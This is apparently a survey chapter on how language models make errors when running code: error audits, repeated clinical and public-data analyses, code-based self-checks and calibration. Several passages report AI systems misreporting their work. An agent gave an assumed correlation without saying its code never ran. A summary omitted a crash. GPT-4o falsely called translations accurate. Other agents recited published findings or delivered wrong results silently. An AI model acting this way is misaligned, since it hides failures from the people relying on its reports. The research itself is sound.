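Suppose a model answers 100 questions in words and gets 30 wrong, 18 through arithmetic, eight through a wrong value and four through wrong logic. Wrong values cause 27% of the failures. If an interpreter then removes all 18 arithmetic errors and changes nothing else, 12 failures remain, and wrong values cause 67% of them. The share of wrong-value errors has more than doubled, but their number is still eight. If running code had created new errors of this kind, the number would have risen, for example from eight to eleven.

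The TAT-QA audit does not show whether using programs reduced the number of value-grounding errors. Chen and colleagues say these errors are also common with chain of thought, but they give no breakdown for it. Codex scored higher on TAT-QA with programs, so it made fewer errors in total, but the number of value-grounding errors may have stayed the same or risen.

If an audit assigns only one cause to each failure, the count in one category can rise even though the model has made no new mistakes. A written solution may contain both a wrong value and a miscalculation, and the auditor may count it under arithmetic. Once Python does the arithmetic, only the wrong value remains, so the same failure moves to the category for wrong values.

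Some failures combine a calculation error with another kind of mistake. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) has a separate category for these in its audit of a model without tools. The model played Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. It often made calculation errors with both three and four numbers, but it made planning errors much more often with four. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, some of the computation failures that a tool did not correct also involved mistakes such as following a loop incorrectly, which the right value could not repair.

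A convincing test would give the same model the same questions with and without code. The same judges would check every answer, including the correct ones, for every type of error and report each type as a share of all answers. Ideally the judges would not know which answers used code, but that is difficult when those answers contain programs.

### Time series with and without code

In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) tested two open models on multiple-choice questions about trends, unusual values and similar features of time series, which are measurements in order of time, such as daily temperatures. Each model was tested in three conditions. It either saw the numbers and answered without code, could examine the numbers only by writing Python, or had both the numbers and Python.

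Code helped most when the model could also see the data. On a set of 746 questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 65.3% with the data alone, 70.4% with code alone and 78.0% with both. On a second set of 2,000 questions, it scored 55.6%, 63.0% and 65.6% respectively. qwen3-next-80b, tested only on the smaller set, scored 63.5% with the data alone, but fell to 56.4% with code alone and rose to 68.1% with both. Rechtorík and colleagues attribute the fall to its weaker programming.

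Part of the gain came from shorter answers. Without code, gpt-oss-120b ran out of space before finishing 26.8% of its answers on the smaller test, compared with 8.2% when it had both the numbers and Python.

A language model then checked every answer, right or wrong, for a list of problems. The table gives some of the rates for the two models and two tests combined. One answer can have several problems, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

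| Problem | Numbers only (%) | Code only (%) | Numbers and code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable strategy | 33 | 10 | 9 |
| Suitable strategy but wrong method or threshold | 7 | 24 | 19 |
| Unsupported assumption about the data | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Misinterpreted results | 40 | 33 | 32 |
| Coding mistake that affected the result | – | 4 | 3 |
| Number found in neither the data nor the output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
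| Wrong final answer | 41 | 37 | 31 |

These are rates across all answers, so a fall in one problem does not automatically raise the others. With code, the models chose an unsuitable strategy much less often but more often chose the wrong method or threshold within a suitable one. Some increase would be natural, because only answers with a suitable strategy can have this problem, and there were more of them. But even among those answers, the rate rose from about 10% with the numbers alone to 27% with code alone and 21% with both, assuming the judge never labelled the same answer as having both problems.

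This supports a limited version of the claim that running code shifts errors from one kind to another. Total errors fell, and poor choices of method offset part of the improvement in strategy. Rechtorík and colleagues say that coding agents fail more subtly, by misinterpreting the results of their tools. Their rates support the idea that the errors changed, but misinterpretation fell from 40% to 33% with code alone.

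One question was how the period of a square wave, a signal that jumps between two levels, changes over time. The agent wrote a program to find where the signal changed sign. The code ran correctly and found no changes in the second half, where the signal stayed positive. The judge concluded that the agent had relied on sign changes to describe the whole pattern and missed what happened later. Coding mistakes were much rarer, affecting 3–4% of answers.

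Code can also fail with an error message that the user never sees. Another agent was asked whether two series were correlated, but its programs kept stopping with syntax errors. It eventually assumed a positive correlation and gave that as its answer, without saying in the final reply that the calculation had never run.

The judge found almost no numbers that were missing from both the data and the output, with or without code, so running code had few such errors to remove in this test. The dummy data in the particle physics study would fall outside this category, because numbers that a program makes up appear in its output.

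All these rates depend on the judge, gpt-oss-120b, which was also one of the two models under test. Rechtorík and colleagues chose it from five candidates because it agreed best with human labels, at 90.3%, on a development set of 36 answers. That figure is somewhat optimistic because they used the same small set to choose the judge. Two of the researchers labelled these answers independently, and their agreement was only moderate (0.565 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The rise in wrong methods is probably real because it is large, but differences of a few points do not mean much.

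### Errors in the argument and errors in the answer

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues made a similar comparison on competition mathematics. Solutions written with an interpreter had fewer arithmetic errors but more errors of logic, assumption and strategy. The share of solutions that GPT-5, the judge, found error-free also fell, whereas removing arithmetic errors alone would have raised it.

Yet six of the seven models gave more correct final answers with the interpreter, so at least some of the additional errors must have been in arguments that still led to the right number. Such errors matter to someone who wants a proof, but they are weak evidence that code creates new wrong answers.

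Counting the questions that a model gets right only without code would measure new wrong answers more directly. In Lin and Xu's experiment on competition problems, the model solved far more problems only with Python than only without it.

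## Repeated analyses of real data: do the results agree and are they right

Someone analysing new data usually has no known answer to check against, but can run the analysis several times and see whether the results agree. In 2026 several groups gave models real data and an open-ended task, repeated the analysis in separate sessions, and compared the results with each other or with an expert's analysis.

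### Eighteen analyses of the same eye records

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent for Clinical Data Analysis*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat a published study that Fu had led. The original study, at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, covered 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision. Clinicians measure sight by how many letters a patient can read on a chart, and the study estimated how long eyes took to reach 70 letters, how long they stayed at that level, and how long they took to fall to 35 or fewer.

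The researchers used three forms of Claude. Chat is an ordinary conversation, Code writes and runs programs on the user's computer, and Cowork has more freedom to choose the programming language and approach. Each form received three types of instruction, three times each, for a total of 27 runs. In nine runs, Claude only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received definitions of the three outcomes, wrote a statistical plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it carried out a plan the researchers had written. One of the 18 analyses in the last two groups failed completely.

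The table shows two results for the first outcome, the time to reach 70 letters. The hazard ratio relates sight at the start of treatment to the rate at which eyes reach that level. In the published study it was 1.434, so each extra five letters at the start went with a 43% higher rate. Five runs gave the ratio per single letter, as 1.075, so the table shows the five-letter equivalent (1.075<sup>5</sup> ≈ 1.44).

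| Who wrote the plan | Form of Claude | Eyes included in runs 1, 2 and 3 | Hazard ratio in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published study | – | 5,978 | 1.434 |
| Claude | Chat | 5,794; 5,794; 5,794 | crashed; 1.44; 1.44 |
| Claude | Code | 5,794; 5,794; 5,794 | 1.44; 1.44; 1.44 |
| Claude | Cowork | 5,978; 5,978; 5,794 | 1.427; 1.329; 1.427 |
| Researchers | Chat | 5,978; 5,978; 5,978 | 1.260; 1.219; 1.430 |
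| Researchers | Code | 5,978; 5,978; 5,978 | 1.264; 1.436; 1.430 |
| Researchers | Cowork | 5,978; 5,809; failed | 1.433; 1.261; failed |

Wu and colleagues rated the plans from the first Chat run and the second Cowork run as the best of Claude's nine, but these two runs had the worst results. The Chat plan treated sight as a number, in steps of five letters. The script sorted it into categories instead and crashed, and the summary gave the results of a corrected script without mentioning the crash. The Cowork plan left the number of injections out of the model, but the program included it, and the hazard ratio was 1.329. The least specific plan, from the first Cowork run, led to the right number of eyes and a ratio of 1.427. Nine plans are too few to show that planning never helps, but someone who approves a plan still has to check whether the code follows it.

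With the researchers' own plan, the number of eyes was correct in all but one of the completed runs, but the hazard ratios were less accurate. Only four of eight were close to the published value, compared with seven of eight when Claude wrote the plan. The researchers had explained in their plan why the number of injections should be left out of the model, but every completed run included it. Wu and colleagues attribute the low ratios to this, but the four accurate runs included the number of injections too, so the way the code handled it must also have mattered. The lowest ratio, 1.219, is 15% below the published one, but it roughly halves the estimated effect of five extra letters, from 43% to 22%.

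### How 184 eyes went missing

When Claude wrote the plan, it also had to decide exactly which eyes to include. All six Chat and Code runs left out the same 184 eyes, because the code used a strict inequality where the original study had used an inclusive one. A small example with invented scores shows the difference. Suppose an analysis should include every eye that starts with up to 70 letters:

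```python
letters = [66, 68, 70, 70, 73]
strict = [x for x in letters if x < 70]
inclusive = [x for x in letters if x <= 70]
print(len(strict), len(inclusive))
```

The program prints 2 and 4. The second line keeps only scores below 70, so it drops the two eyes that start at exactly 70, which the third line keeps. Both lines run without an error and differ by one character. Every later step then works correctly on the eyes that remain. In the study, the final summaries accurately reported 5,794 eyes because the program had used that many.

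The missing eyes were about 3% of the total and had little effect on these results. The hazard ratios from the Chat and Code runs that did not crash still matched the published one, and the estimated median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, so a reader comparing only the medians would not have noticed that some runs had left eyes out. The same mistake could matter much more in data where many patients fall exactly on the boundary.

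When Wu and colleagues asked Claude about the published study without giving it any files, it gave the correct figure, 5,978. The researchers take the difference between that figure and Claude's results as evidence that Claude computed its results rather than reciting them. They acknowledge that it may have found the published figure through a web search.

### A surprising result that nobody checked

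One of the most serious errors occurred in the second Cowork run that followed the researchers' plan. In this kind of analysis, a program divides each eye's follow-up into intervals and gives each interval its own row. Claude chose Python instead of R, the statistical language used in the original analysis. Its program cut the intervals too finely and produced 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the published analysis.

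The error made the model look better by raising its concordance from 0.749 to 0.867. Concordance measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two eyes will reach an outcome first, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the second outcome, however, the hazard ratio pointed in the wrong direction. Claude wrote that better sight at the start was "paradoxically" associated with a shorter time at 70 letters or more, and explained the result instead of looking for a fault in the program. A reader could not have found the extra rows from the final results, but anyone who compared the row counts would have seen the problem.

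A clinician rated the written summaries of all 17 completed analyses on interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with the original findings. Eight were satisfactory on all three, seven had a minor issue in one, and two had clinically meaningful errors. One of these was the summary with the reversed finding. The other, from the third Cowork run with Claude's own plan, reported that the choice of drug affected how soon eyes reached 70 letters and concluded that aflibercept was superior. The original study had found no such effect. The hazard ratio for sight in that run was accurate, so checking only that figure would have missed the error.

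This evidence covers one model and one cleaned data set, with three repetitions of each condition. It shows in detail how errors arise, but it can't show how often they occur in other work.

### The same task 480 times

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) repeated a simpler analysis many more times. The data were 3,718 records of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, with one file for each year from 2013 to 2024. Models had to combine the files, identify reappointments, calculate the reappointment rate for each organisation and year, test whether that rate was related to the number of appointments, and draw a graph.

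Cui and Alexander gave the task to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They gave the instructions in either one prompt or five, and used four settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. They ran each combination ten times, except with GPT-5-mini, which has no adjustable temperature. They ran that model 40 times at its default setting with each type of prompt, for a total of 480 attempts across all six models.

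How often the code failed visibly depended heavily on the type of prompt. With a single prompt, 239 of 240 attempts produced a regression result, compared with about 170 of 240 with five prompts, where the model wrote a separate script for each step. Gemini Flash 3 succeeded every time with one prompt and never with five, because it always got a file path wrong in the second script. Unlike an agent, the models could not read the error and try again.

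The attempts that finished often disagreed, even at a temperature of zero. Their estimates of the slope, which describes how the reappointment rate changes with the number of appointments, formed clusters, which suggests that runs within a cluster had prepared the data in the same way. Some programs left out whole files or read the years differently. Others sorted tied records in a different order, so a different appointment counted as the first. Some programs dropped the records that had no organisation, about 1.5% of the total, while others kept them.

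The conclusions varied less than the slopes. Most attempts found no statistically significant relationship, as did the researchers' own analysis. Only a few, all with a single prompt, gave results an analyst might have called significant. A user who ran the task once would probably have found no significant relationship, but could have reported quite a different reappointment rate. When the models' rates differed from the human analyst's, they were almost always lower.

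### Teams of people disagree too

Cui and Alexander compare this spread with studies in which many research teams analyse the same data. In the best known, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty found a significant effect and nine did not. Cui and Alexander note that human analysts also differ mainly in how they prepare data. But the pair had only one human analysis of the New Brunswick records, so they could not compare the sizes of the two spreads.

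In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents that could run and revise their code the football data, data from a trial of AI tools for programmers, and an American election survey. Four models produced 4,946 analyses. Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models, then read the full record of each run and rejected a third for faults such as invented results or the wrong target quantity. The remaining 3,303 analyses still included opposite conclusions on all three questions.

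The agents all had to estimate the same quantity, so their disagreement came from more than different interpretations of the question. For example, they chose different control variables and ways to calculate uncertainty. Agents encouraged to search for supporting results also backed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible. Filtering narrowed this difference but did not remove it. A user who keeps asking for another analysis until one supports a favourite idea may have a similar effect.

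### Python, R and Stata

Repeating a task in another programming language seems a stronger check than repeating it in the same one. In a January 2026 article in *Health Economics Review*, Winberg, Tsai and colleagues compared ChatGPT's code in Python, R and Stata, a statistics package common in economics. According to Towards Data Science's *Can AI write your code?*, the researchers used problems from a textbook, *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, which supplies data and reference code for all three languages. One problem was whether legalising abortion early in five American states affected gonorrhoea rates among girls and women aged 15 to 19.

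Three researchers each worked in one language (Python, R or Stata), running ChatGPT's code and reporting errors back to it. A fourth repeated every task in all three languages with a new account. They recorded crashes separately from code that ran but needed changes to give the right result. ChatGPT was accurate on most tasks in Python and R and less reliable in Stata. Python and R have more public examples for a model to learn from, which may explain the gap, but the researchers did not test this. The study used ChatGPT-4.0 Pro, which is now old, and covered only three statistical methods, so it is weak evidence about current models.

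A larger comparison suggests that the programming language matters less once a model can run its own code. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) tested six models on 40 tasks in the same three languages. The models succeeded 84% of the time when they only wrote the code and 97% when they could also run and revise it. Almost all the failures that raised an error disappeared, but only about half of those that gave a wrong result without an error did.

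If nearly all of the remaining 3% are silent failures, and running the code halved the number of silent failures, then about 6% of the original attempts failed silently and 10% failed loudly. By this rough estimate, silent failures became less common, but their share of all failures rose from about 38% to nearly 100%.

Code in a second language is also a weaker check if a model produces it by translating the first program. *ChatGPT as a Tool for Biostatisticians* (2025) found that GPT-4o could translate statistical models from SPSS to R and from R to Python, but often simplified them. It explained the difference in 80% of the conversations, but falsely claimed that some scripts were accurate translations. Even a careful translation will preserve any misreading in the original program.

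### Different results that are both right

Two correct calculations can give different numbers. In *Can large language models accurately compute descriptive statistics from structured datasets?*, Sebo and Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for simple summaries, such as means and quartiles, of two small data sets. Each model analyzed each data set six times. The two models always agreed, but 48 of their 624 results differed from Stata's. These were the same eight pairs of quartiles in all six repetitions.

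The difference came from the definition of a quartile. One data set had the prices of 74 cars. To find the lower quartile, Stata calculates 74 × 0.25 = 18.5 and takes the next price in the sorted list, the 19th, which is $4,195. The models' results matched another standard definition, which gives a position of 1 + 73 × 0.25 = 19.25, a quarter of the way from the 19th price to the 20th, or $4,220.25. When Sebo and Wang specified Stata's definition, both models gave Stata's numbers. The researchers could not tell whether the models had run code, but running it would not have settled the disagreement, because both calculations are correct.

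The hazard ratios of 1.075 and 1.434 in the eye study are a similar case, because they describe the same relationship in different units. Including the number of injections in the model was different, because the plan had explicitly excluded it. An analysis is wrong if it contradicts the question, the data or its own stated method. If several options fit all three, any of them is defensible, but the analyst should report the choice. The 184 missing eyes fall in between. The instructions gave no exact boundary, so a strict inequality could have been a deliberate choice, but it was not reported as one.

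Specifying the method in advance can help distinguish analysts' choices from errors. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study, and the estimates clustered around that team's result. In the eye study, the researchers' plan removed most of the disagreement about which eyes to include, but Claude still added the number of injections. Disagreement that disappears when the instructions become more specific probably came from choices they had left open, while departures from explicit instructions are errors.

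Defensible choices can still lead to a false conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told agents to hold opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. The two sides tended towards opposite answers, and the difference between their average estimates was 72% of the difference between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller difference remained when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes, which means the agents had found effects that did not exist.

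Another model passed 86% of these reports, and 31 of a sample of 40 got a pass from a majority of expert reviewers. But the reviewers saw a summary of the method, not the code, so they would probably have missed an error like the strict inequality. They also agreed with each other only weakly. Passing such a review shows that a method is reasonable as described, but not that the program carried it out correctly or that the agent didn't pick it for its result.

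### When agreement means little

Agreement between runs is strong evidence that a result is correct only if the runs tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each of six runs has a one-in-five chance of a particular error. All six will make it about once in 16,000 cases if the errors are independent, but once in five cases if the error comes from an ambiguous instruction that every run resolves the same way.

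The eye study is closer to the second situation. All six Chat and Code runs left out the same eyes, and one Cowork run reached the same total, so a majority vote among the nine runs would have chosen the wrong number by seven to two. Comparing the other two Cowork runs with these seven would have led a reader to the boundary. Comparing intermediate results, such as the number of eyes or rows, can therefore reveal more than comparing final answers, which may match even when the programs differ.

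Using different models makes the runs more independent, and Cui and Alexander recommend models from at least two companies. But GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the same definition of a quartile every time. That choice was valid, but two models could just as easily share a faulty one. Bertran and colleagues warn of blind spots that models may get from their training data. In their early tests, some agents repeated the published findings of the football study instead of analysing the data. Such agents would agree with each other whatever the file contained.

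Letting agents read each other's work can make them agree more without making their agreement more informative. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a test in which agents analysed the same data and then went through a round of AI peer review. Some of their results moved closer together, apparently because the agents imitated the examples they had seen rather than evaluating the methods.

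A run that exactly matches an expert's published numbers can also reproduce weaknesses in the expert's analysis. After the main experiment, Wu and colleagues tested the published eye study's statistical models and found that several variables violated an assumption of the method. The original code also did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient. Claude's analyses had the same weaknesses. When the researchers asked for diagnostic tests, Claude ran them in 17 of 18 runs, but it had never run them on its own in the original analyses.

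## Experiments that add a check to the executed program

Running an analysis again often repeats its mistakes, so some experiments add a check instead. In mathematics, the model usually writes further code to test its own answer, which researchers call self-verification. In data analysis, separate software can compare each operation with what the files contain. Either check gives the model a chance to correct a mistake that produces no error message, as long as the check doesn't depend on the same mistake.

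### GPT-4 tests its own answers

An early experiment used GPT-4 Code Interpreter, the version of GPT-4 that could write and run Python. In *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Ordinary GPT-4 had scored 42.2%, or 50.4% when it wrote out its working. GPT-4 Code Interpreter scored 69.7%.

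To find out where the gain came from, the researchers restricted how often the model could run code. Its accuracy was 6.9 points higher with a single program than with none, and higher again with no limit. Repeated runs let the model try again after an impossible result. In one problem, a bus comes every 20 minutes from 5:13 a.m., and Jerry reaches the stop at 8:35. The model's first program gave him a wait of −311 minutes. The model wrote that a wait can't be negative and tried again. It got 331 minutes twice, rejected that as longer than the gap between buses, and then reached the correct answer of 18. This kind of check would have missed a wrong but plausible first result, such as 12 minutes.

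Zhou and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to verify its answer with code. If the check confirmed the answer, the model gave it as final. If the check failed, the model was supposed to revise the solution and check again, though it sometimes skipped the second check. If the model found no suitable test, it gave the answer anyway, and the researchers recorded the check as uncertain.

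Three attempts at one problem show how this worked. The task was to add up all positive integers *r* whose least common multiple with 700 is 7,000. In one attempt, the model found 1,000 and 7,000, calculated the least common multiple of each with 700, and correctly answered 8,000. In another, it added up the multiples of 700 that divide 7,000 and gave the wrong answer, 12,600, without checking it. In a third, it started with 1, 2, 5 and 10, and its check showed that some of these failed. It then changed the list and, without checking again, answered 18,720, which is also wrong.

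The check in the successful attempt is much easier than the problem, because testing a number already found takes one calculation. However, the check does not look for missing numbers, so it would have passed even if the model had found only 1,000.

| Condition on MATH | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.2 |
| GPT-4 with chain of thought | 50.4 |
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter | 69.7 |
| The same, with a check in words | 69.3 |
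| The same, with a check in code | 73.5 |
| The same, with a check in code and a weighted vote over 16 attempts | 84.3 |

Checking in words also took extra effort, but it did not improve accuracy, which fell in four of the seven subjects. So the code check did not help merely because it asked the model to recheck its answer. A model rereading its working tends to follow the same steps, while a program that puts the answer back into the problem can produce a result that conflicts with that working.

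### Votes that count confirmed answers more

For the last row of the table, the model attempted each problem 16 times and the researchers combined the answers in a vote. In a plain majority vote every attempt counts once. Here an attempt's weight depended on its check:

score of an answer = *w*<sub>T</sub> × (confirmed attempts) + *w*<sub>U</sub> × (uncertain attempts) + *w*<sub>F</sub> × (rejected attempts)

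Suppose the model makes five attempts at the problem about 700 and 7,000. Two attempts give the correct answer, 8,000, and the check confirms both. The other three give 12,600, and the check marks one as uncertain and rejects two. A plain vote picks 12,600 by three to two. With weights of 1 for confirmed, 0.5 for uncertain and 0.2 for rejected, 8,000 wins with a score of 2, against 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9 for 12,600. But if a faulty check had confirmed all three wrong attempts, 12,600 would have won the weighted vote by three to two.

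Zhou and colleagues found that the weighted vote consistently beat a plain vote when confirmed answers counted most, and did worse when rejected answers counted most. The checks therefore provided information about which answers were right. But the rise from 73.5% to 84.3% reflects both the weights and the use of 16 attempts instead of one, and the number of attempts alone can make a large difference, as it did for PAL on GSM8K.

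*Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) separates the effect of extra attempts from the effect of weighting the votes, although its weights come from a small trained component instead of code. On 500 problems from MATH, the model scored 69.9% with one attempt, 77.5% with a plain vote over eight, and 78.2% with a weighted vote over eight. The difference between the two votes is within the margin of error. Weighting helped more with only two attempts, raising the score from 70.0% to 72.7%, because a plain vote between two different answers is always a tie. If code-based weights behave similarly, most of the 10.8-point rise for GPT-4 came from the additional attempts.

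### What confirmation leaves out

On average across five sets of attempts, 95.9% of the answers that GPT-4's code confirmed were correct. This figure excludes answers whose check failed or was uncertain. Zhou and colleagues don't state how many answers the code confirmed, but their other results set an upper limit on that number.

They report that recall, the share of correct answers that the check confirmed, was 5.6 points above the model's accuracy, which puts it at about 79%. About 73.5 of every 100 answers were correct, so the check confirmed at most 58 correct ones (0.79 × 73.5). If these were 95.9% of all confirmed answers, the check confirmed at most about 61 in 100. It left at least 39 unconfirmed, and roughly four in ten or more of those were correct. A missing confirmation is therefore a weak sign of a wrong answer. Some correct answers probably counted as rejected because the model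 repaired them after a failed check and did not test them again.

The problems with confirmed answers may also have been easier than the rest. If so, the model would have got many of them right without a check, and the gap between 95.9% and 73.5% would overstate what the check contributed.

The benefit varied by subject. Accuracy rose from 77.2% to 85.6% in number theory, but only from 53.4% to 54.0% in geometry. Zhou and colleagues suggest that geometry problems often depend on images as well as text. A program can usually check a numerical answer by substituting it into the original equation, but it may have no equally simple test for an answer about a figure.

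A check can also repeat the original mistake. One problem gives the points *A* = (1, −11, 2), *B* = (3, −4, 1) and *C* = (−2, 1, −1) and asks for the angle at *B*, which is 120°. The calculation needs the directions from *B* to *A* and from *B* to *C*. The following program reverses the first of these by mistake and then applies a check that the model used in one of its attempts:

```python
import numpy as np
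A = np.array([1, -11, 2])
B = np.array([3, -4, 1])
C = np.array([-2, 1, -1])
u, v = B - A, C - B
size = np.linalg.norm(u) * np.linalg.norm(v)
angle = np.arccos(u @ v / size)
print(round(np.degrees(angle)))
print(round(size * np.cos(angle)), u @ v)
```

The program prints 60, which is wrong, and then 27 twice, so the check passes. The last line only reverses the step that produced the angle, using the same `u` and `v`, so the check would pass for any two directions. The model had applied it to a correct answer, so it did no harm, but it gave no evidence that the answer was correct.

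In another attempt, the model did reach 60° and chose a better test, the law of cosines, which uses the distance from *A* to *C*. That distance doesn't depend on the direction of `u`, and the check failed, as it should have. The model then attributed the discrepancy to the direction of the vectors and kept 60° as its answer, so the independent check didn't help.

### Newer checks for mathematics

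*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) has a small model turn the calculations in a proposed solution into code and discard the solution if the results don't match. The model then scores the remaining solutions. Small models need this help because they can't reliably check even simple sums. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model became much less accurate at verifying calculations as the number of three-digit numbers in them increased, and running code largely removed the drop. With this method and several attempts per problem, the 1-billion-parameter model beat an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH.

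Kang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument about a model that must judge whether *a* + *b* = *c* for all values of *a* and *b* below *M*. They show that in their setting a model without a tool has to memorise an amount of information that grows with *M*³, while a model with a tool that checks the sum has to memorise none. For three-digit numbers, the table of possible equations has about two billion entries. The setting treats addition as a list of facts, so the result has little bearing on a model that has learned the procedure for adding.

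Code that follows a proposed solution can catch a miscalculation, but it will usually repeat a misreading of the problem. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tells the checking model not to assume that the working is correct and to recalculate the answer from the problem where possible, so that it doesn't translate flawed reasoning directly into code. This makes the check more independent, but the checking model could still misread the problem in the same way.

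Checking in words seems to have become more useful since 2023. *AgentV-RL* (2026) describes a model whose judgements of solutions improved substantially when it followed a structured procedure, even without a tool. Python improved them further on both mathematical test sets. In 2023, GPT-4 was only told to check its work, which may explain why it gained nothing. The newer model ran Python slightly more often before correct verdicts (1.60 times on average) than before incorrect ones (1.34). This is consistent with the code helping, but solutions that are easy to judge may also be easier to write tests for.

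Voting among several checks, like voting among several answers, reinforces a wrong rule that the model applies consistently. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models on judging the steps of mathematical solutions, some of which the researchers had altered. On one measure with altered solutions, voting lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score from 76.3% to 32.0%. Voting did help another model, Qwen3-14B, locate errors after suitable training. Using a vote to correct a misunderstanding that the checks share is a clear case of what Cai and colleagues call "control mismatch", in which a remedy addresses the wrong kind of error.

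### Confidence in a program's answer

A user who can't check every answer benefits from knowing which ones are doubtful. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 60% of the time when it is 60% confident. Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023) compared the calibration of PAL and chain of thought in *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*. They sampled ten solutions to each problem and took the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence.

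They then sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose all ten solutions agree on 60 of 100 questions, and the model gets 54 of these right. On the other 40, six of the ten solutions agree, and the model gets 20 right. The first group has a confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 90%, and the second has a confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 50%. Weighting each group's gap by its share of the questions gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10, where 0 would be perfect.

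The experiment covered two OpenAI models, two open LLaMA models and five sets of problems. PAL had the lower calibration error in all ten comparisons with OpenAI models and in five of the ten with LLaMA models. The table shows the results on the two sets of school problems.

| Model | GSM8K, chain of thought | GSM8K, PAL | GSM-Hard, chain of thought | GSM-Hard, PAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
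| LLaMA2-70B | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

PAL was also more accurate in nearly all of these comparisons, and high accuracy can improve calibration by itself. A model that is always certain and right 98% of the time has a calibration error of only 0.02. Kabra and colleagues used a statistical model to control for accuracy, and PAL still reduced the calibration error by 0.103 for the OpenAI models and by 0.067 for all four models together. For the LLaMA models alone, they found no significant effect. The errors in GSM-Hard's answer key add some uncertainty, since a confident correct answer can be marked as a confident mistake.

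Kabra and colleagues think that programs are better calibrated because they resemble each other more than written solutions do. Most programs define variables, calculate, and return a result, and only the calculation varies much. But agreement that comes only from similarity can be misleading. When the researchers lowered the temperature of LLaMA2-70B from 0.5 to 0.1, its programs became even more alike, and the calibration error on GSM8K rose from 0.036 to 0.257 because the ten programs now agreed even when they were wrong.

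In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead measured confidence by asking the model to state it as a number. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, in three conditions: without a tool, with a prompt to use Python, and after reinforcement learning with Python. They compared its confidence only on questions it got wrong in all three conditions. On the 2025 AIME, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 96.8% without a tool, 90.4% with the prompt and 87.9% after training.

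Using Python made the model only slightly less overconfident. After training, it got 19.8% of the AIME problems right and was still nearly 88% confident when it was wrong. The prompt alone lowered accuracy on the easier MATH problems from 63.4% to 48.6%, while training raised it to 77.0%.

Web search instead raised the same model's confidence in wrong answers. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Python sometimes returns an error message, which the model can take as a sign that something is wrong, but a search nearly always returns some text, relevant or not. If they are right, a formulation error would not reduce the model's confidence, because the program runs without an error message.

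They then tried rewarding the model for accurate confidence as well as correct answers. If *q* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the reward is:

- for a correct answer, 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²)
- for a wrong answer, −β₂*q*²

With β₁ and β₂ both set to 1, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and only 0.01 at 10%. The reward for a correct answer is always at least 1, so the model can't increase its reward by giving a wrong answer with low confidence. This reward scheme reduced the calibration error from 0.151 to 0.057 on the MATH problems and from 0.687 to 0.519 on the 2025 AIME. The AIME error is still very large, so the stated confidence was of little use on the hard problems. The researchers tested the effect of Python on only one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

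### Silent errors in an agent that reviews its work

In data analysis, there is often no equation into which an answer can be substituted to check it, so some agents have a language model review the plan, code and output at each stage. DS-STAR, for example, describes the available files, writes code in steps and repeatedly checks whether its work is good enough.

In *Fail Loudly*, a September 2026 preprint, Yan, Deng and colleagues examined what such a review misses. They ran DS-STAR on 1,054 tasks: 500 from DA-Code, 450 on financial data from DABStep, and 104 from KramaBench, which requires an agent to find and combine many kinds of files. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of these runs (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure. In 84, it delivered nothing.

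The audit excludes errors that a review had already removed, but it shows that a language model can miss many silent errors even after repeated checks. A model that misunderstands a column when writing code may make the same mistake when reviewing it.

### Comparing operations with the data

Yan and colleagues built an agent called RADAR that uses ordinary software for part of the checking. Before the analysis, RADAR profiles the files and records what it has looked at and how completely. The model then does the analysis using eight kinds of operation, such as loading a table, listing the values in a column, running a database query in SQL, or running Python. It has to name the tables each operation uses. The software records every result and compares each SQL query with those records before running it.

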